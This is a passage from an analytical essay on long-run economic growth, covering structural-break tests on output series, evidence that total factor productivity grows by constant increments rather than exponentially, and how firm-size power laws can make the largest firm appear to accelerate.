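Ben-David and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis in 24 of the 32 series when they allowed two breaks, compared with 16 when they allowed only one. Most countries grew faster after the second break than before the first, including most of those that had slowed since the war. The rejections don't show that growth accelerated, because the null hypothesis was not constant growth. For the United States, they could reject it by letting the level of output shift without any change in the growth rate. They also acknowledge that output data alone can't distinguish a permanently higher growth rate from a very long transition back to the old one.

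Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, tested whether long-run growth is constant, using at least 139 years of data on output per person. They distinguished countries whose output per person always returns to one trend line, countries whose trend line shifts up or down but keeps its slope, and countries whose growth rate changes permanently. The United States and Canada fitted a single trend line, three other rich countries had shifts in level, and seven rich countries and four Asian ones had lasting changes in growth rate.

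Sobreira, Nunes and Rodrigues (2013), in *Characterizing economic growth paths based on new structural change tests*, criticised this line of work for first testing whether shocks last and then using the result to choose the break test, because an error in the first step carries over to the second. Their own test combines a statistic suited to lasting shocks with one suited to passing shocks, and gives more weight to whichever fits the data. Its null hypothesis is that the growth rate does not change. They placed nine of 23 countries, including the United States, Canada and Germany, on a constant trend from 1870 to 2008. They found shifts in level in six others and lasting changes in growth in the remaining eight, including Britain.

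Sobreira and colleagues warn that failing to find a break doesn't prove that growth was constant. Two breaks in opposite directions can offset each other and go undetected, and a country can count as having a constant trend even if it departs from that trend for decades, as long as it eventually returns. The test also ignores breaks in the first and last 15% of the data, so it couldn't have found one after about 1987.

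*Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2014) compiles long series of hourly productivity for 13 countries and looks for breaks in their trends. It finds a large wave of fast growth following the technologies of the second industrial revolution, such as electricity, and a small one following information technology. The large wave reached the United States between the world wars and the other countries after 1945. US productivity growth increased again in the mid-1990s and slowed in the mid-2000s, while euro area productivity growth slowed in the mid-1990s.

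These waves are compatible with steady growth in output per person because working hours also changed. If output per hour grows by 2.8% a year while hours per person fall by 0.8%, output per person grows by 2%. The stability of the US series may therefore be partly due to changes in hours that happened to offset changes in productivity.

The waves are also evidence against the natural null hypothesis for hourly productivity, which is simple exponential growth with an unbroken trend. But growth that speeds up and then slows isn't superexponential either. The latest breaks are the least certain, because few years of data follow them. If hourly productivity growth varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year, comparing ten years of growth with the next seven can detect only a change of about 1.5 points or more.

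### Choosing the frontier

Whether growth in the leading economy was constant depends on which country represents it. Sobreira and colleagues applied the same test to both countries in the same dataset and found constant growth in the United States but a lasting change in growth in Britain. Britain led when the data begin and the United States led for most of the twentieth century, so each is a reasonable choice for part of the period.

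A series that switches to whichever country is ahead can accelerate even when no country does. Suppose the leader grows at 1% a year and a rival that is 30% poorer grows at 1.8%. The rival takes the lead after 45 years, and growth in the series jumps from 1% to 1.8%. On a log plot, each country follows a straight line, and the highest of several straight lines can only bend upward. A sum of steadily growing economies also accelerates, but in this series the change comes at the moment of overtaking.

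Following one country avoids this, but analysts usually choose the country because they know it did well. If 16 countries start out equal, each with expected growth of 2% a year and independent lasting shocks of 2% a year, the richest after a century will on average have grown about 0.35 points a year faster than expected, purely by luck. The extra growth is spread evenly over the century, so it raises the average growth rate without making growth accelerate. After the date of selection, the leader's expected growth falls back to 2%, which can look like a slowdown.

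The choice of country can also hide acceleration. The United States was still catching up with Britain in the late nineteenth century, which probably raised its early growth. If so, the growth rate at the productivity frontier rose more than it did in the US series.

England's long record has the same selection problem. People study England after 1600 so closely because growth there continued. Historians have described long periods of growth elsewhere, including in Song China, the Islamic world and the Netherlands, and in Bouscasse and colleagues' model, incomes can rise for centuries and then fall back once productivity stops growing. The wider samples are selected too. Ben-David and colleagues' 16 countries were all rich by the late twentieth century, so any that were poor in 1870 must have grown unusually fast.

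Roodman uses France as the frontier and didn't choose it only for its later growth, but France was seldom the most productive country in the industrial era. No single country avoids all these problems, so a claim about acceleration at the frontier is much stronger if it holds for both a spliced series and several individual countries.

### What the price index leaves out

The price indexes behind all these series often add a new product some time after it reaches the market, so they miss some of the steepest falls in its price. If a product makes up 1% of spending and its price halves before statisticians include it, they miss about 0.7% of growth.

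Unmeasured growth changes the trend only if the amount missed changes over time; if it is the same every year, true growth is higher than measured growth but has the same trend. For instance, if statisticians missed 0.2 percentage points of annual growth in 1900 and 1.2 points in 2000, while measured growth stayed constant, then true growth rose by one point, and no test on the official series could detect the rise.

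A steady measured growth rate can also mislead about what is growing. *Non-exponential growth theory* (2024) models an economy in which a constant number of new goods appear each year, and finds that measured growth can continue without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods. This is because statisticians weight each good's growth rate by its share of spending. Suppose output of each new good grows by 4% a year for a few decades and then stops growing. If goods still in their growth phase always receive half of all spending, measured growth stays at 2% a year indefinitely, even though no individual good keeps growing and the number of goods rises by only a constant amount each year. A straight line on a log plot of GDP is therefore good evidence of exponential growth in GDP as statisticians define it, but weaker evidence of exponential growth in any physical quantity.

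### Why growth stopped accelerating

Growth in the leading economies accelerated at first. Productivity growth in England was close to zero before 1600, while US output per person was growing by almost 2% a year by the late nineteenth century. These are different measures, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. The US rate then stayed nearly the same for about 150 years, which needs explaining.

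In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) attributes the end of accelerating growth to falling birth rates. Until about 1880, growth reinforced itself through the loop in Kremer's theory: new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. Then people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output still paid for more capital and better technology, but it no longer led to more people. Davidson argues that capital and technology alone don't reinforce each other strongly enough to keep growth accelerating.

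The timing fits well, but this is a single event, and many other things changed in the late nineteenth century. The English evidence also casts doubt on the loop's strength. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and in their preferred model the margin of error includes zero. A weak link from income to population growth could still matter over thousands of years, and ideas also came from abroad, but the link seems too weak to have driven most of England's acceleration between 1600 and 1860.

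The other explanation is that research effort has kept growing while new ideas have become harder to find. Jones pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers doing research had risen exponentially while growth had not risen at all. This contradicts the growth models of the early 1990s in which the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. A modified equation fits better:

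g = c·R/A^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, A its level, R the research effort and c a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. For g to stay constant, R must grow β times as fast as A. With β = 2, research effort growing at 3% a year sustains technology growth of 1.5%.

Davidson attributes the end of acceleration to the broken loop, and the steady growth that followed to ideas becoming harder to find. But the second explanation doesn't show why growing research effort offset that difficulty so closely for so long. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, which should eventually have slowed the growth of research and then of income. One answer is that a rising share of people went into research and workers became better educated. The average American adult had 9.3 years of schooling in 1950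 and 12.6 in 1986. Neither increase can go on forever, so the steady growth may have depended on temporary gains.

The two explanations predict different outcomes if output could again produce more researchers, for instance AI systems that do research. If acceleration stopped because the loop from output to researchers broke, restoring the loop should make the growth rate rise again and keep rising. If ideas are getting harder to find, the result depends on how fast research effort can expand. With β = 2, a lasting increase in the growth of research effort from 3% to 6% a year would raise technology growth from 1.5% to 3% a year, where it would stay.

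With a fully restored loop, better technology would let the economy add researchers and equipment at an ever faster percentage rate. Technology growth would keep rising, though more slowly than if ideas weren't getting harder to find. Roodman's model behaves the same way. But if people, energy or anything else essential stayed fixed, research effort might rise only in proportion to technology. The equation would then become g = c·A^(1−β), and with β = 2 each doubling of technology would halve the growth rate. If the loop isn't restored, Davidson expects slower population growth to reduce the growth of research, and considers long-run stagnation highly plausible. In the same example, if research effort grew by 1% a year instead of 3%, technology growth would gradually fall from 1.5% to 0.5%.

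## The evidence that productivity grows by constant amounts

US output per person has grown at too steady a percentage rate since 1870 for the growth to have been additive over the whole period. The case for additive growth is stronger for total factor productivity (TFP), although economists usually assume that TFP grows exponentially. Lange and colleagues reviewed the main growth models and found that the standard ones produce exponential growth because they assume a constant rate of technological change. These models are therefore not evidence that the rate is constant.

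*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) tested whether total factor productivity (TFP) grows exponentially and concluded that it rises by a constant amount each year instead. On a scale where US TFP was 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. Growth therefore started at 2.45% a year, halved by the time TFP had doubled about 40 years later, and fell to about 1% after 60 years. On this view, constant increments explain the slowdown in percentage productivity growth that has puzzled economists since the 1970s.

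### Forecasting the second half of the record

In Philippon's simplest test, two forecasters in 1983 have data going back to 1947. One fits a straight line to TFP and the other fits a straight line to its logarithm. Both lines fit the past about equally well, but only the line fitted to TFP itself comes close to the actual 2019 level. As a rough illustration, if TFP starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by exactly 0.0245 a year, it reaches 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019. Extending the average percentage growth of 1947–1983 would give 3.54 in 2019, which is 28% too high.

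This result could depend on the choice of 1983, so Philippon also made a new forecast every year. Each forecast uses a running estimate of the trend, which moves 5% or 10% of the way towards the latest year's growth. The table gives the typical forecast error with 5% updating, as a percentage of average TFP.

| Series | Years ahead | Additive | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1890–2019 | 10 | 8.6% | 10.7% |
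| United States, 1890–2019 | 20 | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| Average of 23 countries, 1890–2019 | 10 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| Average of 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 | 10.2% | 16.2% |

Exponential growth can slow by chance, which would make additive forecasts look better. Philippon (2023), in a revised version of *Additive Growth*, checked how often this happens by simulating 5,000 histories of exponential growth, each 73 years long, with average growth of 1.36% and independent yearly shocks of 1.22%. The additive model forecast better in about a quarter of them, but its typical error was smaller by at least 1.5 percentage points in only 2% of all histories and 4% of those in which growth slowed.

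The actual post-war gap was 1.6 points with 5% updating but 1.35 points with 10%, so the result is somewhat less secure than these percentages suggest. Because the simulations keep the true growth rate constant, they show only that chance alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown. The true exponential growth rate could have fallen for another reason, such as smaller gains in education.

### Two models with drifting trends

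Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, allow for this by letting the trend change in both models. (The first author is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who tested US output per person.) In the additive model, A is TFP and b is the trend increment:

A_t = A_(t−1) + b_t + σ_a·ε_t

b_t = b_(t−1) + σ_u·u_t

In the exponential model, g is the trend growth rate:

A_t = A_(t−1)·(1 + g_t)·exp(σ_g·ε_t)

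g_t = g_(t−1) + σ_ν·ν_t

The shocks ε, u and ν are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so each σ sets the size of a shock. A shock ε permanently changes the level of TFP but not its trend, while u and ν change the trend.

The estimates are based on US data from 1890 to 2022, excluding 1942–1946, with total factor productivity (TFP) set to 1 in 1890. Maximum likelihood gives σ_a = 0.069 and σ_u = 0.005 for the additive model, and σ_g = 0.032 and σ_ν = 0.001 for the exponential model.

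Each year's change in TFP combines the trend with a shock, so the trend has to be estimated. A Kalman filter does this by comparing actual TFP with the model's forecast each year and adding a fraction of the forecast error to the estimated trend. The fraction depends on how large the trend shocks are relative to other shocks, and for the additive model it settles at about 7%. For example, if the estimated trend is an increase of 0.07 a year and TFP actually rises by 0.17, the forecast error is 0.10 and the new estimate is 0.077.

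The estimated shocks imply that the exponential model absorbs only about 3% of a lasting change in the trend each year, so it takes more than 20 years to absorb half of the change, compared with about 10 years for the additive model. This slower adjustment puts the exponential model at a disadvantage after a slowdown, although the speed was determined by the model's own fit to the data.

### Scoring ten-year forecasts

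For each year, Jones and colleagues simulate each model forward from the trend estimated with the data available by then. The simulations give a probability density for TFP ten years later. The model's log score is the logarithm of that density at the value TFP actually reached, so a model scores well if it gave a high probability to values close to the outcome. The cumulative log score (CLS) is the sum of these scores over all years.

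The difference between the two totals, D = CLS(additive) − CLS(exponential), determines how much weight the additive model gets:

weight = 0.1·exp(γ·D) / (0.1·exp(γ·D) + 0.9)

The starting probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, put 90% on the exponential model. Setting γ = 1 would give Bayes' rule. Jones and colleagues use γ = 0.25, which makes the weight respond less to each forecast. They chose this value because Bayes' rule assumes that one of the two models is exactly right, which is implausible, and because assuming normal shocks makes the evidence look more precise than it is. The table shows how much the choice of γ changes the results.

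| D | Weight with γ = 1 | Weight with γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 69% | 19% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 58% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

Even the lower weights may overstate the evidence. Forecasts made in neighbouring years share nine of their ten years, so a single surprise enters the total about ten times, but γ = 0.25 divides the total by only four. Philippon had handled this more carefully in 2023 by calculating the correlations between overlapping forecasts, and still found that the probability of the additive model was essentially 1 at every forecast horizon except the one-year horizon.

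### What the US data favour

The comparison is inconclusive up to about 1960. TFP grew so slowly before the First World War that the linear and exponential curves hardly differ, and neither model could have predicted the acceleration that followed. The estimated increment rises from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, and stays near that level afterwards. Philippon dates the break to 1933 using a formal test, but it could have happened anytime from the late 1920s to the Second World War.

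The weight on the additive model stays near 10% until the 1970s, then climbs to nearly 100% and stays there except for a short dip in the 2000s. Robert Solow, whose 1957 study of US productivity shaped how economists measure TFP, had data only from 1909 to 1949. On that data alone, the weights barely move from their starting values, so Solow had no reason to reject exponential growth.

Jones and colleagues get a final weight near 100% in several other versions, including those with forecasts 5 or 15 years ahead, with trends that tend to return to an average, and with shock sizes estimated only from data available at the time.

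### Other countries

They repeated the exercise for 23 countries, including the United States, using data from 1950 to 2022. The additive model's typical ten-year error is smaller in 22 of them, and in the median country it is 44% smaller. They list Greece as the exception in their table but Ireland in their text, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

This evidence is weaker for the frontier than the number of countries suggests. Catch-up growth slows as the gap with the frontier closes, which favours an additive model even if productivity at the frontier grows exponentially. Increments have not been constant everywhere either. Philippon finds that annual increments, measured in units of US TFP in 1947, fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards in the euro area, and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan. Growth in both slowed even more than the additive model predicts. In the United States,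 the increment rose slightly, from 0.023 to 0.027.

Korea and Taiwan are more surprising, since both are famous for their growth miracles. Taiwan's TFP rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, and a straight line fits it well, which implies that its growth rate fell from about 6.5% a year to 1.3%. Korea's TFP is also close to linear for long periods. China's results are ambiguous, because its TFP went from stagnation to rapid growth around 1980 and sped up again between 2000 and 2010.

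Jones and colleagues word the conclusion more narrowly in the version of the paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued later in 2026. In the abstract, they claim strong evidence only for the United States and describe the international series as consistent with the additive model. They also call growth "conditionally additive", meaning that, given what is known so far, the expected size of the next increment does not rise with the level of TFP.

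### What professional forecasters expect

Professional forecasters have a practical reason to use whichever model works, so Jones and colleagues tested which model better matches their forecasts. They took ten-year forecasts of output per hour from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which go back to 1992, and forecasts from the US president's Council of Economic Advisers. They converted both into TFP forecasts and scored the models against these as if they were actual outcomes. The weight on the additive model approaches 100% for both sources, but for the Council it drops when the unusually optimistic forecasts of 2017–2021 are included. Where the survey and the additive model disagreed, the additive model was usually closer to what happened, especially between 2010 and 2020.

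But these forecasts are weak evidence of which curve the forecasters had in mind. At current growth of 1% a year, an additive forecast and an exponential one differ by only 0.5% after ten years. A forecaster who believed that growth was exponential but had slowed would therefore publish almost the same number as one who believed it was additive. The results show that forecasters' expectations fell faster than the estimated exponential model's predictions.

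### How long the curves take to separate

Jones and colleagues estimate how long one would have to wait to tell the two patterns apart. Suppose TFP starts at 1 with a known trend of g, and each measurement has a random error of σ that does not carry over to the next year. The curves are n standard deviations apart when

e^(g·t) − 1 − g·t = n·σ

For small values the left side is roughly (g·t)²/2, which gives

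t ≈ √(2·n·σ)/g

With g = 2%, σ = 1% and n = 2, the wait is √0.04/0.02 = 10 years. If the errors are proportional to the level of TFP, the estimated wait is about 12 years.

These waits are too short for real data, as the paper partly acknowledges by calling the calculation informal. In both of its main models, yearly shocks are permanent, so the typical deviation after t years is σ·√t instead of σ, and the wait in the same example is about 20 years. With the post-war US averages of 1.36% growth and 1.22% shocks, the wait is about 37 years, even if the forecaster knows the initial trend exactly. The data since 1947 cover only about two periods of that length, so they can't be overwhelming evidence by themselves.

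### Does the result come from falling volatility?

The LessWrong essay *Report likelihood ratios* criticised the 2022 paper because the paper's likelihood ratio in favour of additive growth fell from about 50 to 1.56 when the shocks in both models could shrink over time. Philippon had presented the steadier growth rates after the Second World War as evidence for the additive model. TFP growth rates varied by 4.9 percentage points before the war and 1.5 after it, while the absolute changes varied almost as much after the war as before. The model succeeds in explaining the size of the shocks, but this does not show that it has the right shape for the trend.

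The same problem affects the main 2026 comparison. Its exponential model uses shocks of 3.2% for every year, because a single estimate covers both the turbulent decades before 1945 and the calmer ones since. These shocks imply a typical ten-year forecast error of about 12% of TFP, or 0.94 when TFP is near 8, its level around 2019. The additive model's typical error is about 0.30 at any level of TFP. If both models had forecast TFP exactly right, the additive model would still gain about 1.1 points of log score a year when TFP is near 8, only because its forecasts are narrower. Twenty years of such gains would raise its weight from 10% to above 95%.

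In the appendix to the 2026 paper, Jones and colleagues let the volatility of both models change at three dates, and the weight on the additive model still ends near 100%. When they compare only the central forecasts, ignoring the spread around them, the typical ten-year error is 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential one. In the 2023 version, Philippon had already given the exponential model shocks of constant absolute size, like those of the additive model, and the additive model still performed better at horizons longer than a year.

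So falling volatility does not explain the whole result. But the paper gives only the final weight for the version with volatility breaks, not the difference in log scores, so it isn't clear how much of the evidence remains. The one-year horizon matters because, if a model is exactly right, its one-year forecasts contain all the information in the series, and multiplying their densities gives the likelihood of the whole record. The essay's ratio of 1.56 is a ratio of such likelihoods. The 2023 results were not decisive at one year, so the case for additive growth rests on longer forecasts. These are a sensible test when every model is only approximate, but few of them are independent.

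The essay's other objection was that long British data favoured exponential growth once both models had the same number of breaks. Jones and colleagues answered this for the United States but not for Britain, because they ran a test with equal breaks only on US data since 1890. They allowed two breaks in each trend, at least 20 years apart, and the additive model did better. It also did better when it had one break and the exponential model had two.

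The British series is also weak evidence of how TFP grows. Philippon had no figures for capital and hours, so he estimated TFP by raising output per person to the power of two thirds, which is valid only if hours per person and capital's share of income stayed constant. Before 1914, growth was so slow that the additive and exponential models had similar forecasting errors in many countries, so the older data give little support to additive growth.

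### Growth between the two patterns

The scale effect B is −1 for additive growth and 0 for exponential growth. Values in between produce a curve that bends upward less sharply than an exponential. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that "there are models with weaker convexity that we could not reject".

If total factor productivity (TFP) rose from 1 to 2.76 between 1947 and 2019, it would have been 1.88 in 1983 on a straight line and 1.66, or 12% lower, on an exponential. An intermediate curve with B = −0.5 gives 1.77, about 6% below the straight line. Lasting shocks of 1.22% a year give the midpoint a standard deviation of about 5%. The exponential is therefore a little over two standard deviations from the straight line, but the intermediate curve is only about one from either.

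Jones and colleagues also suggest that existing technology neither helps nor hinders the next advance, so new ideas add to knowledge without multiplying it. But constant increments in productivity imply this only if research effort is also constant, and research effort has grown greatly. They accept that the additive model doesn't explain why so much more research has not sped up productivity growth.

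### Why output still curves upward

Additive TFP does not mean that output rises by a constant amount. When TFP goes up, investment becomes more profitable, so firms install more capital per hour worked. In the standard model they continue until k^(1−α) is proportional to A, where k is capital per hour and α is the weight on capital. Output per hour is A·k^α, and substituting for k gives

output per hour ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

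With α = 0.3, the exponent is 1.43. If TFP rises in a straight line from 1 to 2.76, output per hour rises from 1 to 4.3. The yearly gain in output per hour increases by about 55% over the period, while the growth rate falls from 3.5% to 1.3%. Philippon shows that in the long run the gains keep increasing without limit while the growth rate falls towards zero, so living standards would rise by more dollars each year. Total output also depends on hours worked, so a growing population adds to its growth.

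The upward curve depends on which measure of productivity is linear. The TFP series that fits a straight line best includes the effects of better education. If schooling improves more slowly than it did in the twentieth century, the increments in TFP could shrink.

Philippon uses the model to forecast US output in 2060, holding population constant. The additive model predicts 1.59 times the 2020 level, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76. The exponential model predicts a doubling, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6. Most of this difference comes from the starting growth rate, not the shape of the curve. The exponential forecast uses the average growth rate of the previous 40 years, 1.2%. But an increment of 0.027 on a TFP level of 3 means growth had fallen to 0.9% by 2020. An exponential forecast starting from 0.9% gives about 1.7, which removes roughly three quarters of the gap.

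### Steps that add up to acceleration

Constant increments fit the period since about 1930, but over several centuries the increments themselves have grown. Philippon joined British figures up to 1930 to US figures afterwards and found periods of linear growth beginning around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The table sets TFP to 1 in 1930. Its growth rates are the increments divided by the approximate TFP levels in the joined series.

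| Period | Yearly increment | Growth at the start | Growth at the end | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 4.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

The growth rate of TFP falls within each period, but its average rises from one period to the next, roughly in proportion to the level of TFP. This corresponds to a scale effect of about 1, although three averages are far too few to estimate it properly. TFP can therefore grow by constant amounts over decades and still grow superexponentially over centuries.

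Joining the two countries' data probably exaggerates the last step. The increment rises ninefold in the combined series, but only about 3.5-fold in the US series alone. The method also changes in 1930, from an estimate based on output per person to measured TFP.

Philippon links the steps to technologies used throughout the economy, such as electricity, and proposes a model in which a new era can begin in any year with a small probability. Each era's increment is proportional to the level of TFP when the era begins. If this proportion were the same in every era, average growth over many eras would be roughly exponential. In the historical series, the proportion rose from 0.35% to 0.94% and then to 4.4%, so growth accelerated.

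Three steps are too few to give a good estimate of p, the yearly probability that a new era begins, or to predict the size of the next step. In the 2022 version, Philippon puts p at 0.5% to 1%, which implies an 18% to 33% chance of a new era within 40 years. The additive forecast for 2060 leaves this possibility out, so its narrow range applies only if no new era begins before then.

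## Why the largest firm can seem to accelerate when ordinary firms do not

A country's productivity can grow steadily, or even slow down, while its largest firm grows faster and faster. The size of the largest firm depends on how fast firms grow, how many there are, and how unequal they are in size. A change in the number of firms or in their inequality can look like accelerating growth.

### Does size affect growth?

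Gibrat's law holds that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Gabaix (2008), in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, separates it into two claims: large and small firms grow equally fast on average (the law for means), and their growth rates vary equally (the law for variances). The law for means amounts to a scale effect, B, of zero across firms. If B were 0.55, a firm 1,000 times larger than another would grow about 45 times as fast.

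Across all firms, the evidence on the law for means is mixed. *Large Firm Dynamics and the Business Cycle* (Carvalho and Grassi, 2018) cites two studies, from 1987 and 2013, that traced the exceptions to small new firms and found no systematic link between size and growth among large ones. Because these studies compare many firms in the same years, they are better evidence than any single firm's history against the idea that a firm's growth rate rises with its size. They do not show whether the growth rates of all firms have risen together over time.

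The law for variances fits less well. Amaral (2001) reports that the spread of growth rates falls with firm size as a power law, and Gabaix puts the exponent at about −1/6. At that exponent, the growth rates of firms 1,000 times larger vary about a third as much. If large firms were bundles of independent small ones, their growth rates would vary only a thirtieth as much, so luck affects very large firms far more than their size suggests.

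Much of this evidence comes from Compustat, a database of publicly listed firms. In 1997 it had 4,267 firms with at least 500 employees, while the US Census counted 16,079. Gabaix suspects that small listed firms are unusually volatile, because firms often list when they have a chance of growing quickly. If so, Compustat would exaggerate how much volatility falls with firm size.

### The tail of the size distribution

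Random growth of this kind tends to produce a few giant firms and many small ones. Suppose that in each period a firm's size, relative to the average, doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3, so that its expected relative size stays the same. Suppose also that a floor stops firms from shrinking indefinitely. Because firms are twice as likely to halve as to double, the distribution of sizes is stable only if there are half as many firms at each size as at the size below it.

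This is a power law, which in general has the form

P(S > x) = (k/x)^ζ

where S is a firm's size, k is the scale of ordinary firms and ζ is the tail exponent. In the example ζ is 1, so firms ten times as large are ten times as rare. If ζ is 1.2, they are 16 times as rare. Lowering the chance of doubling from 33.3% to 30.3% is enough to raise ζ from 1 to 1.2.

The standard random-growth model roughly reproduces the distribution of firm sizes, but not how firms move within it. *Firm Sizes* (Axtell, 2006) compared the model with real firms and found that real firms' sizes fluctuate quite differently.

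*Zipf distribution of US firm sizes* (Axtell, 2001) gives the best-known estimate of ζ, using data on all tax-paying US firms. Its figure for 1997 is 1.059, with a standard error of 0.054. A preprint, *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001), gave 1.008 for size by employees and 1.039 for size by revenue. Adding 15.5 million businesses without employees lowered the employee-based figure to 0.963.

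These estimates come from straight lines fitted to counts of firms in size classes. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* warns that line fitting can bias the exponent and understate its error.

The power law also seems to fail at the very top. In the preprint's counts, 232 firms had at least 29,525 employees. With ζ = 1.06, about 23 of them should have had at least nine times as many, but only six did. Gabaix suggests antitrust laws as a possible reason. An exponent estimated from millions of ordinary firms may therefore not describe the few largest.

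### The size of the largest firm

The expected number of firms larger than x is N·(k/x)^ζ, where N is the total number of firms. The largest firm should be roughly at the size where this number equals one:

largest ≈ k·N^(1/ζ)

*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) applies the same reasoning to other ranks. The firm at rank r has a size of about k·(N/r)^(1/ζ).

If ζ stays fixed while k grows at a rate g_k and N at a rate n, the largest firm grows at g_k + n/ζ. For example, if ordinary firms grow by 2% a year, their number grows by 1%, and ζ is 1.06, the largest firm grows by about 2.9%. It outgrows ordinary firms because the largest firm tends to be bigger when there are more firms. But its growth rate is constant, so growth in the number of firms cannot by itself make its growth superexponential.

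The formula is more reliable for growth rates than for sizes. With 4.8 million employers, a smallest size of one employee and ζ = 1.059, it predicts a largest firm of about 2 million employees, but the largest firm in 1997 had fewer than 800,000. This kind of error cancels out of growth rates if the shape of the distribution stays the same.

### When the tail gets thicker

If ζ falls, the largest firm gets an extra boost. Its growth rate becomes

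g_k + n/ζ + ln N · d(1/ζ)/dt

Suppose there are N = 5 million firms, k and N stay constant, and ζ falls steadily from 1.2 to 1.0 over 50 years. The largest firm starts at N^(1/1.2) times the ordinary scale and ends at N times that scale. It therefore grows by a factor of N^(1/6), or about 13, relative to ordinary firms.

The largest firm's extra growth also speeds up, because a steady fall of 0.004 a year in ζ raises 1/ζ by 0.004/ζ² a year, which gets larger as ζ falls. The extra growth is 15.4 × 0.004/1.44 = 4.3% a year at the start and 15.4 × 0.004 = 6.2% at the end. On a log plot, the largest firm's path bends upward even though ordinary firms haven't grown at all.

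While ζ falls, the largest firm's growth accelerates fairly slowly. If ordinary firms grew by 2% a year, the largest firm's growth would rise from 6.3% to 8.2%, which corresponds to a scale effect of only about 0.07. The start of the decline in ζ has a larger effect. If ζ had been constant before, the largest firm's growth would jump by 4.3 percentage points when the decline began, and a smooth curve fitted across that date would show a stronger acceleration.

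Measured tails have in fact thickened. Chen (2026), in *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms*, estimated ζ from official size classes using a simple formula:

ζ = −ln(share of firms above the higher threshold / share above the lower one) / ln(higher threshold / lower threshold)

In the United States, about 11.4% of firms have at least 20 employees and 0.4% have at least 500, which gives a ζ of about 1.04. Chen found that ζ fell between 1978 and 2019, and tax records suggest that the decline may go back to 1918. In a panel of 33 rich countries, ζ also tended to fall as output per person rose. Chen cites a study of confidential Census data in which ζ for the top 1% of US firms fell from 1.17 in 1995 to 0.99 in 2014.

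The effect on the largest firm depends on how ζ declines over time. In Chen's fitted trend for 1978–2019, the gap between ζ and 1 shrinks by 1.9% a year, from about 0.11 to 0.05. With 5 million firms, this would add about 2.5% a year to the largest firm's growth at the start and 1.3% at the end. The largest firm would still pull away from the others, but more and more slowly. A thickening tail therefore makes the largest firm seem to accelerate only if 1/ζ rises at an increasing rate or the period includes the start of the decline.

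Chen also shows in a theoretical model that the tail can thicken without the economy's growth accelerating. Firms in the model learn only from firms more productive than themselves, so large firms have as much room to improve as small ones. The tail keeps getting thicker even though Gibrat's law for means holds at every date and total growth approaches a constant rate. In the model, the thickening is part of economic growth, but other causes could produce the same distribution.

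### Luck at the top

Even with a stable tail, the largest firm's size is very uncertain. When ζ is 1, it has a one in ten chance of being less than 0.43 times the formula's value and a one in ten chance of being more than 9.5 times that value. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the average size of the largest of N draws. With ζ = 1.059, rare, enormous draws raise that average to about 17 times the formula's value, while the median is only 1.4 times it. When ζ is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

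This uncertainty can make an estimate of growth unreliable. If an analyst compares the largest firms at two dates 50 years apart, and luck at one date is independent of luck at the other, the standard error of average growth is about 3.6 percentage points a year, more than half of the extra growth in the worked example. In practice the same firm may remain the largest for decades, so its luck changes slowly. This makes the series look smoother and the trend look more certain than it is. Carvalho and Grassi show that with a finite number of firms the size distribution keeps fluctuating, so part of any change in ζ is also due to chance.

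Changes in which firm is largest also introduce a bias. If two firms are equally large, and one grows by 10% while the other shrinks by 10%, the size of the largest firm rises by 10% although their combined size stays the same. A series that tracks the largest firm each year always records the better outcome. Like the spliced series of leading countries, it can show accelerating growth even when every firm grows at a steady rate. An analyst can check for this by also recording how much each year's largest firm grew over the following year.

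### Choosing winners, counting mergers

Tracing today's largest firms back in time creates a different bias. Suppose 500 firms start out equal and have independent, lasting shocks of 12% a year, the volatility Gabaix uses for the productivity of large firms. After 50 years, the largest will typically be about 13 times the size of the median firm, purely by luck. That luck adds about 5 percentage points a year to its growth. As with countries chosen for their later success, it raises average growth without making growth accelerate.

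Choosing a firm for its recent growth does make its growth appear to accelerate. In the same example, the firm that grew fastest over the last ten years will have beaten the average by about 11.5 percentage points a year during that decade, but before then it will, on average, have grown no faster than other firms. People who study a firm because it has just boomed are selecting it this way, whether or not they intend to.

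Growth within firms is also uneven. *Growth through Innovation Bursts* (Berlingieri, De Ridder and colleagues, 2024) finds that French manufacturers add products in bursts, and that revenue from a product tends to grow fastest in the first few years after its launch. If a firm's revenue data end during a burst, they will curve upward, but that curve is little help in predicting the firm's growth over the next decade.

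Mergers can raise the size of the largest firm without adding any production. With ζ = 1, the second-largest firm is typically about half the size of the largest, so a merger between them would make the largest firm about 50% larger. A wave of mergers late in the record would look like acceleration. To correct for this, researchers can add the merged firms together for the earlier years too, and treat splits the same way.

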